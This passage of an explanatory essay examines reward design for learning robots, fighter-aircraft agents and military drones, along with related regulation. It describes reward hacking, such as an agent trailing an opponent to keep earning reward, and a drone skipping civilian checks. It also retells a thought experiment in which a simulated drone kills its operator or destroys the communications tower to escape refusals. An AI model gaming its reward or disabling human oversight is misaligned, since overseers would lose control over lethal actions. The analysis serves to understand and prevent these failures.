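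Constraints suit some of these harms better than penalties in the reward. If a controller separate from the policy limits the robot's force, that limit protects the patient even when the reward is wrong. Preventing pain and protecting dignity depend mostly on a person who can stop the robot and on staff who ask the patient about the experience afterwards.

### Rules for machines that change by learning

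The Machinery Regulation, which covers many industrial and service robots, is part of how European law deals with machines that keep learning. It will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly.

The regulation has special rules for "self-evolving behaviour", which includes behaviour that changes through machine learning. Manufacturers must log the machine's safety-relevant decisions and ensure that people can still intervene, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). If a self-evolving component performs a safety function, an outside body must assess it, according to *EU Machinery Regulation*, a guide from the testing company Nemko. A network that decides when an arm must stop for a person would need this assessment. A network that only learns to fold shirts faster might not, even if the faster movements are more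 dangerous. The logs can help accident investigators, but they record the machine's decisions, not the reward that shaped them.

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

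The amendment also took machinery out of the AI Act's main regime. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Cars also have their own approval laws, so most of the act does not apply to them directly.

High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A robot that retrains every month may therefore lose its exemption if a new policy counts as a significant design change. A related rule in the act covers when systems that keep learning need a new assessment. Changes that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not require a new one.

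The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers include a plan for future changes in their application for approval. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time. For example, a maker of surgical robots might plan to retrain a network that recognises blood vessels and release the new version only if it passes a fixed test.

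The guidance also explains which changes still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The guidance is not binding, but the plans have a basis in statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had such a plan. Researchers found all four elements they looked for, including a plan for notifying users, in 72% of the plans. In late 2024, according to Healthcare Dive, an FDA official said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device. The plans have therefore mostly governed updates that a company makes and checks, and there is little experience with devices that learn from each patient.

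A United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Member countries have six months to object, so the regulation should apply from early 2027 in the countries that use it. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Countries with other approval systems have a parallel text, a Global Technical Regulation, which they have to write into their own law.

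The UN rules are based on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this with setting a single performance threshold. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) also lists a safety management system, testing (in simulation, on tracks and on roads), and monitoring once vehicles are in service for the parallel text.

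Only the AI Act explicitly requires a maker to state the objective. Under Annex IV, the technical documentation of a high-risk system must describe what the system is designed to optimise for and the relevance of its different parameters. From August 2028, this should apply to many surgical robots. The Act does not clearly require the documentation to include the reward function itself, and the documentation goes to authorities and assessors, not to patients. Whether other robots will face the same requirement depends on what the Commission adds to the Machinery Regulation.

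The FDA's plans and the UN safety case focus on how the system performs. A company may have to explain its reward as part of its methods or evidence, but neither set of rules appears to require this in every case. There is a good argument for focusing on performance, since a car that crashes every 111 metres will fail a road test whatever its reward. Knowing the reward is more useful for judging behaviour that testers have not seen, such as how the car drives in a new city or after the next round of training.

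### Reward Reports

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a document that would record this information and change along with the system. An earlier white paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), had introduced the idea as documentation to write before a system goes into use. A Reward Report has six sections:

- **System details** name the organisation responsible and the dates when the reward is in use.
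- **Optimisation intent** covers the goal, the quantities in the reward, known cases of reward hacking, and quantities that the designers monitor but do not reward.
- **Institutional interface** lists the people affected and explains how they can contest the system's decisions.
- **Implementation** explains how the designers chose and scaled the reward terms, and how they measure them.
- **Evaluation** gives the test results and discusses how far they apply to real use.
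- **System maintenance** sets dates for reviewing the report and events that trigger an earlier review, and keeps a log of changes and the reasons for them.

Gilbert and colleagues consider the change log the main difference between their reports and existing documents such as model cards, which describe a trained model at one point in time. For the hypothetical fleet whose robots passed people 2% closer after every update, a report could have required monitoring passing distance and reviewing the system if it fell below 95 centimetres, which would have happened at the third update.

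The report is also meant to cover changes in the world around the system. Suppose pedestrians learn that driverless taxis always stop for them and start stepping into the road more often. Even if the software stays the same, a test from the year before no longer reflects the conditions it works in. Gilbert and colleagues call this exogenous feedback, and they think designers cannot fully capture it in a reward, so someone has to keep looking for it.

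There is little sign that companies use Reward Reports. Gilbert and colleagues wrote one for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, with help from its designers, and others as examples for a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. The Reward Reports website offers a template and invites contributions, but it lists no company or regulator that has adopted the format. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) supports the idea, presenting the reports as a model for documenting systems after release, but this doesn't show that companies use them.

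Lambert writes in *Deep RL Course* that the job of documenting these systems falls to the public because the companies behind many of them are largely unregulated. Volunteers can record how a driverless taxi behaves and when its behaviour changes, but they can't document how its designers weighted a collision against a minute's delay unless the company tells them.

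## Air combat: how reward terms became tactics

Lockheed Martin published every term in the reward for an agent that flew a simulated fighter aircraft, whereas companies seldom publish the reward weights for driverless taxis. Its engineers had entered the agent in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran in 2019 and 2020. Readers can trace several of the agent's tactics, and perhaps its one important defeat, to particular numbers in the reward.

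DARPA wanted to know whether a program could learn to dogfight (fight another aircraft at close range) before it put such programs into real aircraft. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting contest on behalf of its organiser, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The eight teams included a university research institute, several small companies and Lockheed Martin. They competed in November 2019 and January 2020, held a practice tournament in May 2020, and met online for the finals that August. The laboratory built training opponents for them, of which the simplest flew straight and level and the best had learned by fighting copies of itself.

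### A score for aim and distance

Each fight was between two simulated F-16s and lasted up to five minutes. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever its nose pointed within one degree of it from a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, the Lockheed Martin team's paper, give the damage per second as

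damage = (3000 − d) / 2500

where d is the distance in feet. The damage is 0 at 3,000 feet, 0.4 at 2,000 and 1 at 500. Below 500 feet it drops to 0 again. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or when it flew below 1,000 feet. If time ran out first, the fight was a draw.

The simulator rewarded an agent only for damaging its opponent, which an untrained agent almost never does. A nose pointed in a random direction would be within one degree of the opponent about once in 13,000 tries, and the opponent would also have to be in range. Lockheed Martin's policies sent 50 commands a second and were trained with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a hit ten seconds away counted for less than 1% as much as an immediate hit. Without some other reward, training would have done little to teach them to get into a good position.

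Pope and colleagues therefore shaped the reward, giving the agent credit for things that lead to a hit. The organisers, DeMay and colleagues, warn that shaping often rewards behaviour the designer did not intend and fixes part of the solution in advance. They trained their own best agents on a series of increasingly difficult tasks, which they say can make shaping unnecessary. Lockheed Martin's engineers saw fixing part of the solution as an advantage, because it let them build in what fighter pilots knew and produce several agents with different styles.

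### What the terms paid for

Lockheed Martin's agent, called PHANG-MAN, had three policies that could each fly the aircraft, and a selector that chose between them ten times a second. Their rewards combined some or all of these terms:

- a position term, which pays for being behind the opponent with the nose on it and charges for being in front of it;
- a pointing term, which charges for any angle between the nose and the opponent, whichever way the opponent is facing;
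- a closing term, which pays for approaching from behind, but pays little at short range so that the aircraft does not overshoot;
- a hit term, which pays for having the opponent in the gun's sights;
- a matching charge for being in the opponent's sights;
- a charge for flying low, which starts a few hundred feet above the 1,000-foot limit;
- a charge for getting too close from behind, which also discourages overshooting.

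The control-zone policy's reward included every term except the pointing term. The rewards for the two shooter policies included only the pointing term, the two terms for hits and the penalty for flying low. The table shows the value of the position and pointing terms at each step, calculated from the published formulas.

| Where the agent is | Position term | Pointing term |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent, nose on it | +1 | 0 |
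| Beside the opponent, nose on it | 0 | 0 |
| In front of the opponent, nose on it (head-on) | −1 | 0 |
| In front of the opponent, tail towards it | −1 | −1 |

Under the position term, flying head-on at an opponent is as bad as being chased. The term is based on pilots' training, which describes a "control zone" behind an aircraft's tail, about 20 degrees wide at 2,000 feet and 40 degrees wide at 4,000. A pilot in this zone has an advantage that the opponent cannot remove. The policy learned to seek and hold that position.

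The shooters' only penalty for attacking head-on is for being in the opponent's sights, and the reward for having the opponent in their own sights roughly cancels it. They learned to attack from every side, including the front. Their pointing term is also steepest at small angles. Reducing the error from 10 degrees to 1 adds about as much reward as reducing it from 147 degrees to 90, so they had a strong incentive to perfect their aim.

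The shooters differ from each other in how the hit term depends on distance. Here are its values at four distances, beside the damage that the contest counted:

| Distance | Damage per second in the contest | Aggressive shooter, reward per step | Conservative shooter, reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 feet | 0.12 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 1,950 feet | 0.42 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1,200 feet | 0.72 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
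| 800 feet | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The aggressive shooter earns more reward for closer shots, down to about 1,000 feet. According to Pope and colleagues, it takes the shots that do the most damage, even when they leave it open to a counter-attack. The conservative shooter earns the same reward at 1,200 feet as at 2,700, so it concentrates on keeping the opponent in its sights, even at distances where its hits do little damage. The penalty for being hit differs in the same way, so the conservative shooter avoids the opponent's sights at any distance, while the aggressive one avoids them mainly at close range.

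The selector's own reward consisted mostly of the two terms for hits, with a small penalty for pointing away from the opponent and the penalty for flying low. Pope and colleagues compared versions of PHANG-MAN by having each one fight 300 times against three of their other agents. The version they entered in the finals won 191 fights and lost 57. A version whose selector had only the terms for hits won 150 and lost 59. When they restored the other two terms and kept the same three policies, the better of two versions won 184 and lost 58. The extra terms seem to have turned draws into wins, although the last two versions had also trained from somewhat different starting positions.

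The position term gives reward at every step, like a reward for standing upright. Shooting down the opponent ends the fight and stops this reward, so a policy could in principle collect more reward by following its opponent for five minutes than by shooting it down. Pope and colleagues do not report that this happened, and each of the three policies could win fights on its own.

### Who shaped them

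Lockheed Martin's engineers wrote the reward terms, with advice from fighter pilots on the control-zone policy. A former pilot and an Air Force officer then watched replays of a few fights, and the engineers revised the rewards until they were satisfied with the behaviour. Almost all the experts surveyed by Booth and colleagues used the same trial and error. The pilot and the officer could recognise good flying without having to score it, but a few replays are unlikely to show a fault that appears only against an unusual opponent.

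The engineers also counted wins and losses against each opponent separately, which revealed weaknesses that an average would have hidden. If one opponent often caused an agent to fly too low, for instance, they knew the agent's set of policies needed one with better low-altitude tactics. No policy was best in every situation. The aggressive shooter did better when a fight started head-to-head, while the control-zone policy did better from neutral positions, where there was time to manoeuvre.

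### Why PHANG-MAN came second

PHANG-MAN won all five of its fights against a human pilot, a graduate of the US Air Force's elite F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. It shot from the front and the side, as the pointing term encourages, and exploited any mistake that gave up the pilot's control zone, as the position term encourages.

PHANG-MAN finished second in the contest after losing the final to an agent from Heron Systems, a defence contractor in Maryland. In most of those fights PHANG-MAN did not survive the first head-on exchange, although Heron's aircraft often had little health left. PHANG-MAN had scored 7% more shots, but from further away, so each did less damage. Inside about 800 feet it tended to break off and prepare for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking.

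Pope and colleagues suspect two causes. For part of the training, they had given both aircraft ten times the normal health so that fights would be longer and include more shooting. This made a good position for the next pass worth more than it would be in the contest. They had also left the opponent's health out of both the reward and the information the agent received, so it could break off when one more hit would have won.

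Their formulas suggest a third cause, which they do not mention. The hit term gives its full reward only between about 1,000 and 2,900 feet, while the penalty for being hit applies from about 400 feet to beyond 4,000. Suppose two aircraft are flying head-on at each other, 800 feet apart, each with the other in its sights. In the contest, both take 0.88 damage per second, so the exchange is even. Under the selector's reward, PHANG-MAN receives about 0.09 per step for hitting and loses 5 for being hit. Breaking off is the sensible response to that reward, and PHANG-MAN did so at about 800 feet.

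The engineers may have intended these distances as safety margins. Pope and colleagues write that the selector's terms for hits resemble the contest's damage formula and so keep its strategy in line with the score. The terms match the formula over most of the range but not at the closest distances, where the contest gave the most damage. Only a new training run with a different distance rule could confirm how much this mismatch contributed to the defeat.

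### The winner's head-on attacks

Heron's agent also fought a graduate of the weapons course, callsign "Banger". It won 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL, and Banger did not score a hit.

In Sandboxx News' *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*, the Heron engineer Ben Bell explains that the agent gave equal emphasis to damaging the opponent and limiting its own risk. If it saw a 51% chance of a kill in a head-on pass, it took it. The arithmetic is simple if one of the two aircraft always dies. When a kill is worth 1 and a loss costs 1, an attack with a probability p of success is worth

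p − (1 − p)

which is positive whenever p is above 50%. If a loss costs 3, the agent should attack only when p is above 75%. An air force that accepted every 51% chance would lose 49 aircraft for every 51 it shot down. That is a good result in a tournament, where a new aircraft appears for the next round. Bell said that Heron could make the agent value its own safety more highly, which might make human pilots more comfortable with it.

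Lockheed Martin's control-zone policy, conservative shooter and selector also gave equal weight to hitting and being hit. An agent's aggressiveness therefore depends not only on these weights but also on the distance at which hits count and on the rest of its reward and training.

Human pilots at the event pointed out that Heron's passes would break the rules of a real training fight. A US Navy squadron commander explains in The War Zone that training rules forbid firing at an aircraft from the front, because two aircraft that point at each other may collide. Most pilots are therefore not in the habit of using the tactic. The shot would also be difficult for a person, who would have about three seconds to work out the range, the plane of motion and how far ahead to aim.

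According to Pope and colleagues, the contest's rules had no penalty for a collision. The human pilot had spent years under a rule forbidding an attack that the agent had practised repeatedly, and the score did not include that rule. The agent's victory was valid under the contest's rules, but part of its advantage came from this omission.

The agents had other advantages. The simulator gave them the opponent's exact position, speed and attitude. Major Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor, told Sandboxx News that perceiving what the adversary is doing is the hardest part of a dogfight. Banger had to do this through a virtual-reality headset. But he could turn at nine times the force of gravity without physical strain, and he made several such turns in the last fight.

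### Safety limits for a real aircraft

DARPA next flew agents on the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16 that belongs to the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California. Two of the companies involved, Lockheed Martin and EpiSci, had competed in AlphaDogfight.

Defense News reports that the simulated agents had not yet learned to follow safety guidelines or the rules of combat training. They also did not have to avoid breaking the aircraft. A real F-16 can suffer structural damage if it turns too tightly, and *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the developers added those limits before the live dogfights.

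Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, gives the official account. The team made 21 test flights, starting in December 2022, and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that work. In September 2023, the X-62A fought an F-16 flown by a human pilot. It flew defensively at first, then attacked, including in nose-to-nose passes where the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the agent at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

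Under AlphaDogfight's formula, an agent that comes no closer than 2,000 feet can inflict at most 0.4 damage per second, less than half the rate possible at 500 feet. So the tactic that won the contest would have lost much of its value in these flights, even with the same reward.

The team may have implemented the safety norms as penalties in the reward, as limits in training or as separate software that overrides dangerous commands. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that the team encoded "safety algorithms" for the agents and sometimes revised the flight software within a day, but it does not describe how the algorithms worked. Most of the 100,000 changed lines must have concerned something other than the reward, because the reward takes up little code.

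According to a DARPA video, the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight, but officials refused to disclose how many fights it won. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, told reporters that the aim was to show that such agents could be tested safely. Fortune reported that by May 2024, after about two dozen more flights, some versions were already beating human pilots. These accounts don't include enough detail for outsiders to judge how much performance the agents gave up to fly safely.

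James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, pointed out that in 2024 there was no established way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning. The X-62A could fly because it was a research aircraft with safety pilots on board.

### Centaur and the Gripen E

On 28 May and 3 June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab let Centaur, a learned agent from the German company Helsing, control a standard Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea. Centaur flew against a second Gripen with a human pilot in fights beyond visual range, where aircraft detect each other with sensors and use missiles from far away. Helsing (2025) states that Centaur flew the manoeuvres and told the pilot when to fire, and that a safety pilot could take back control at any time.

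Centaur learns by fighting itself in simulation. Helsing estimated that the agent used on the first flights had gained the equivalent of about 50 years of pilot experience in a few hours (Felstead, 2025, *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI*). The same article lists sensor data, the mission plan and the rules of engagement (instructions on when a force may use its weapons) among Centaur's inputs.

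An air force might therefore be able to change the rules for a mission without retraining the agent, much as Apple's simulated cars received their reward weights as an input. But the agent will follow those rules only if its training rewarded it differently under different rules, or if other software blocks actions that the rules forbid. Helsing does not say in its public descriptions which method Centaur uses.

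After the flights, Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer and one of the pilots who flew with Centaur, told journalists that it was "not a given who will win" between the agent and a human, according to Business Standard. *KI-Pilot schlägt menschliche Piloten* (2026) reports that Centaur beat two former military pilots several times in a simulator in September 2026, at a demonstration Helsing staged in Munich for Germany's digital minister. One was a long-time test pilot who had flown for the German armed forces, and the other had flown for the Mexican air force. The report does not give the number of fights or the rules, so it is weak evidence of how often Centaur would win. Helsing also plans to fly its own uncrewed combat jet, the CA-1 Europa, for the first time in 2027, according to n-tv's *Helsings Drohnenjet düpiert in Simulation menschliche Piloten* (2026).

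Saab revealed in November 2026 that it had also been flying its own agents on the Gripen E. *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (Aviation International News, 2026) reports that they have carried out tasks such as assessing an area, denying it to an enemy and judging the damage after an attack. Nilsson said they were ready for operational use and that the timing now depended on how quickly Sweden's defence procurement agency and air force could absorb them, which he suggested might take months or a few years. *Saab har låtit egna AI-agenter flyga Gripen* (Sällström, 2026) reports that the agents are intended to help pilots with tactical decisions and to fly uncrewed aircraft alongside crewed ones.

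Saab now trains its agents on a new supercomputer, which can simulate a one-hour flight test a billion times in the time the company's earlier machines took to do so 1,200 times. This should produce more capable agents, but Pan and colleagues' simulations suggest that it also makes an accurate reward more important.

### What the makers disclose

Saab has described its method in general terms. Nilsson told journalists that development should start with the decision, behaviour or outcome that needs to improve, and that people who understand the constraints, trade-offs and consequences must shape the agents. *Saab unveils its AIFPA, working with its own AI agents* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the company trains agents in simulation, challenges them under difficult and degraded conditions, and gathers evidence before flight tests. Saab revises the agents' tactics with military personnel, as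 Lockheed Martin did on a smaller scale with replays.

Both companies say they use reinforcement learning, but their public statements do not include reward terms or weights. Helsing's product page, *Autonomous air dominance*, credits reinforcement learning with bringing Centaur to human-level performance but does not say what the training rewarded. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how either company's agents weigh a kill against the loss of their own aircraft, or firing a missile now against saving it for a better chance. In a fight with several aircraft, the agents must also weigh danger to a human wingman.

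Militaries have a good reason to keep reward terms secret. An opponent who knew that PHANG-MAN broke off at 800 feet could have won by pressing on, as Heron's agent did without knowing it. This justifies withholding the terms from adversaries and the general public, but an air force that buys an agent needs to know what its training rewarded.

The buyer needs this most when the same agent may fly different aircraft. Saab intends its agents for both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. An air force might accept a 51% chance of winning for an uncrewed jet if it could tolerate losing nearly as many aircraft as it shot down. In a Gripen E, the same setting would also risk the pilot's life. Someone has to choose a different weight for each aircraft or give the agent an input indicating whether anyone is on board.

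## Turning orders and the law of war into objectives for machines

The penalty for losing an aircraft in a reward function specifies how much risk an agent should accept, but not what the mission is for. Armies convey a mission's purpose through commander's intent, a short statement of why an operation is being carried out and its desired end state. Subordinates choose the means and can depart from the detailed plan when events make it obsolete.

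Suppose an infantry company receives an order to hold a bridge until dawn so that a relief column can cross. An engineer might translate this into a reward of 1 for every minute no enemy stands on the bridge. A robot could earn the full reward by blowing the bridge up. If the column changed its route at midnight, the robot would go on defending a bridge the column no longer needed. A human lieutenant would probably make neither mistake. The lieutenant also knows many things the order leaves out, such as not to put a machine gun in the village clinic or use up the battalion's ammunition in one night.

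An engineer can correct each of these faults after thinking of it. A commander who uses commander's intent doesn't have to think of them all, because people who have trained together and follow the same law fill the gaps in similar ways. The closest technical counterpart is *Inverse Reward Design*, which treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted. A robot using that method avoids unfamiliar situations or asks for guidance, but a unit under attack with jammed radios may be unable to do either.

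### Orders and doctrine in a simulated battalion

Researchers at Airbus Defence and Space and the German armed forces have spent several years trying to build orders into learning agents. In *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent*, Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to command a battalion in ReLeGSim, a turn-based simulation in which an attacker must take an area from a defender. The agent controls up to ten companies. It writes commands using 22 symbols, including digits and words such as "attack" and "artillery", and scripts in the simulator carry them out.

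A human operator sets a priority in ordinary language, and the network receives it along with the map and tables of the units on both sides. The researchers wrote a matching reward for each priority. Training began with one fixed objective and some extra rewards to help the network learn. Later, the program drew several objectives at random and used a weighted sum of their rewards. Training a model took a billion simulation steps, or about a week.

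The same policy moved its companies differently when the priority was to attack as quickly as possible than when it was to lose as few of its own units as possible. Training with three priorities was slower at first than training with one, but eventually gave better results. The evidence that the agent follows its priority is a set of maps of the two behaviours, with no count of how often it did what the operator wanted. The operator can use words only to choose among rewards that engineers have already written, so an order such as "hold the bridge unless the column turns back" would need a new reward and more training.

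A year later the team tried to teach doctrine, an army's established way of fighting, by example. Möbius, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Interleaved Online Behavior Cloning for Complex Reinforcement Learning Applications*, wrote scripted agents that follow standard tactics and added an imitation term to the training objective:

objective = reinforcement learning objective + β × imitation term

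The imitation term increases with the probability the learning agent gives to the action the script would choose. In the main experiments, β started at 2 and fell to 0 during training. Scripts guided only the first three of 12 levels, where the agent learned to move units into position and attack from the flank.

The flanking script won just 45% of its own battles, but the guided agent learned in less than half the steps of an unguided one and won more often on the harder levels. Tripling the length of the guidance made the final result worse. The researchers therefore used doctrine as a teaching aid and removed it once it hindered winning. They measured victories but did not check whether the finished agent still followed doctrine.

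In *Advancing Military Decision Support*, Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2025) wanted agents to carry out a given battle plan so that the researchers could look for its weaknesses. They first rewarded units for staying near their assigned paths and penalised them for straying. The reward function grew to more than 200 lines of code with conflicting terms, and the agents still did not keep to the plan. The researchers then used action masking to block every action that departed from it. They report that this worked much better but give no figures for the comparison. They also abandoned language-based commands because the agent produced too many invalid ones.

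The researchers acknowledge in general terms that masking has drawbacks. A unit that must stay on its path cannot leave it to avoid a threat or seize an opportunity, and commander's intent exists to permit such departures. The team had also tried having some agents give orders to others, but the lower-level units struggled to balance following orders with responding to their own tactical situation. These experiments suggest that engineers can constrain machines to follow a plan but have not yet found a way to make them follow its purpose.

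Large language models may help, since they have learned much of what people leave unsaid. TechSpot reports that in a California test, the start-up Scout AI gave a typed order to a model with more than 100 billion parameters. That model planned the mission and passed tasks to smaller models on a ground vehicle and a drone, and the drone destroyed the target. One successful strike shows that such a system can carry out an order, but it does not show how the system would handle an order that no longer served its purpose.

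### Three legal rules

The law of war limits the means commanders may use, whatever they intend. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out three of the law's main rules for attacks: distinction, proportionality and precaution.

Under the principle of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians who are taking part in the fighting, and military objects. Like any absolute ban, this needs a constraint instead of a penalty, such as one that stops a drone from attacking anything its software has not classified as military. How well the constraint protects civilians then depends on how reliable the classification is. Suppose 1,000 trucks drive through a district and ten of them are military. A detector that flags 95% of the military trucks and 1% of the civilian ones will flag about 19 trucks, of which about ten are civilian. On a road closed to most civilian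 traffic, with ten military trucks and ten civilian ones, about 99% of the trucks flagged by the same detector would be military.

Legal status can also depend on facts that a camera does not capture. A surrendering soldier wears the same uniform as one who is fighting. A constraint on target type can therefore enforce only part of the rule, and only where someone has checked that the detector's mistakes will be rare.

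Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. This looks like a reward because it compares two quantities. Suppose an engineer writes

r = value of the target − 10 × expected civilian deaths

and assigns these values:

| Target | Value | A strike scores above 0 if expected deaths are below |
|---|---|---|
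| Supply truck | 5 | 0.5 |
| Radar | 20 | 2 |
| Rocket launcher | 50 | 5 |

Suppose a reward gives 50 points for destroying a launcher and subtracts 10 for each expected civilian death. A launcher strike expected to kill four civilians scores 10, so a program maximising this reward would choose it over a strike expected to kill nobody on a truck worth less than 10 points. If an officer worried about rocket attacks doubles the launcher's value to 100, the program will carry out the strike with almost ten expected deaths instead of almost five, even though nobody has changed the penalty for a civilian death. Engineers could also lower that penalty without anyone outside the team noticing.

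The law provides no such exchange rate. Destroying a launcher about to fire on a town offers a different military advantage from destroying one that has run out of rockets, so the commander has to judge each attack in its circumstances. A fixed limit on expected civilian deaths is safer than a penalty that the machine can weigh against military gains. For example, a commander could forbid any strike with more than 0.01 expected civilian deaths and have the machine refer those cases to a person. If the machine's estimates of harm are good, this keeps it away from most of the cases that need a proportionality judgement, though the limit does not make that judgement itself.

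The principle of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose methods that spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Some of these duties work well as constraints. For example, a drone could be required to view a target from two sides before it attacks and to break off if a person comes into view, but no fixed list of such rules covers "everything feasible".

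A reward can even discourage precaution if the program computes it from the drone's own sensors. Suppose destroying a building earns 5 points, there is a 20% chance that a civilian is inside, and the penalty applies only if the drone has detected the civilian. A drone that checks first and calls off the attack when it finds someone earns 4 points on average, while one that doesn't check earns 5 every time. A simulator could also apply the penalty for civilians the drone didn't detect, but a drone that kept learning in a real war would not be penalized for any that nobody had recorded.

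### Judging in advance or at the moment of attack

In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), Annett and Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that only human reasoning can assess proportionality and the risk to civilians. They would give machines more latitude in sorting intelligence, but they want a person to evaluate and approve the choice of target and the attack. They accept that this takes time but say the delay allows for better judgement.

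In May 2026 the same two researchers shifted their emphasis in an opinion piece for Breaking Defense. *Synthesized Command & Control* calls the usual answer, that no machine may use lethal force without human approval, "as obvious as it is wrong". By the time a person is asked for approval, the machine's software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving that person few options. Requiring approval for every earlier step would give up the speed that makes the machine useful. They therefore want engineers to translate the commander's intent into constraints and weights before the operation starts.

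Their point about narrowed choices matters more as each operator controls more weapons. The drone software company Auterion (2026) announced a live-fire test in Florida in which one operator commanded three strike drones against three targets. *Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that small groups of armed drones in Ukraine decide among themselves which will attack first and when. A person who approves the group's mission does not approve each of those decisions.

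The mechanism they propose is less convincing. They describe a system's behaviour as a spectrum, with slow components for lasting guidance, such as intent and policy, and fast components for reactions to local conditions. A weighting function strengthens or weakens each component as conditions change. The piece reports no experiment, and it is unclear where a legal rule belongs on this spectrum. The ban on attacking civilians is permanent, like the slow components, but it has to take effect within a fraction of a second when a child runs into view. If the weighting can weaken that response, the ban has the same flaw as a penalty, because other objectives can outweigh it.

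The two positions overlap, since the 2025 essay also calls for designers to build legal and ethical limits into the system, but they differ on how much a person must still decide at the moment of attack. The amount left to decide depends on how much a commander can know beforehand. A commander who sends a drone to attack a radar on an empty ridge within the next ten minutes may be able to judge the likely harm and the military advantage before launch. If the drone may instead attack any vehicle in a town over the next day, both can change before it finds a target. Limits set in advance can reduce the number of decisions a person has to make, but a person would still have to make the harder legal judgements.

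### The drone that attacks its operator

The best-known story about a machine resisting human approval is a thought experiment. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. In the story, a simulated drone earns points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but an operator sometimes forbids a strike. Because the refusals keep the drone from earning points, it kills the operator. Its trainers then deduct points for killing the operator, so the drone instead destroys the communications tower the operator uses to send the refusals.

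Many people took this as a report of a real test. An Air Force spokesperson said the service had run no such simulation (Demarest, 2023, *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*). Hamilton also said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment, though he considered the outcome plausible.

Part of the story does follow from reward theory. If each strike earns a reward of 1 and the operator forbids 30% of strikes, a drone averages 0.7 per target when the operator can interfere and 1 when the operator cannot. The drone therefore has an incentive to stop the operator from interfering, just as a robot with a fixed reward has an incentive to avoid being switched off. The second half of the story is also sound, because penalizing one way of stopping the refusals does not discourage the others.

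Whether the incentive exists depends on how approval works:

- If the weapon stays locked until the operator says yes, killing the operator ends the scoring.
- If the drone can fire despite a refusal and still receive the points, it can ignore the operator.
- If the weapon fires unless a refusal arrives, and unapproved strikes still score, the drone gains by blocking refusals.

Only the last arrangement leads to the events in the story. Designers could remove the incentive by awarding points only for strikes the operator has explicitly approved. A milder problem would remain, because the drone could then score more by making doubtful targets look certain to the operator.

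Training also might not produce the behaviour, even if the drone has an incentive for it. The simulator would have to include the operator and the tower as things the drone can destroy. The drone would also have to either attack one of them during training and receive more reward than before, or understand its situation well enough to plan such an attack. A frozen policy that only steers towards missile sites could not learn from an attack or plan one.

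### Target recognition inside a human-drawn area

The armed drones in recent public tests have simpler objectives. In January 2026 a small BAE Systems drone called ALMA, running software from Scaleout, flew over a snow-covered test range in Sweden. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), it detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it. People had set the mission's parameters and started it, and a pilot stayed connected throughout but did not intervene. The drone also relied on a map that a person had drawn (Amir, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, 2026).

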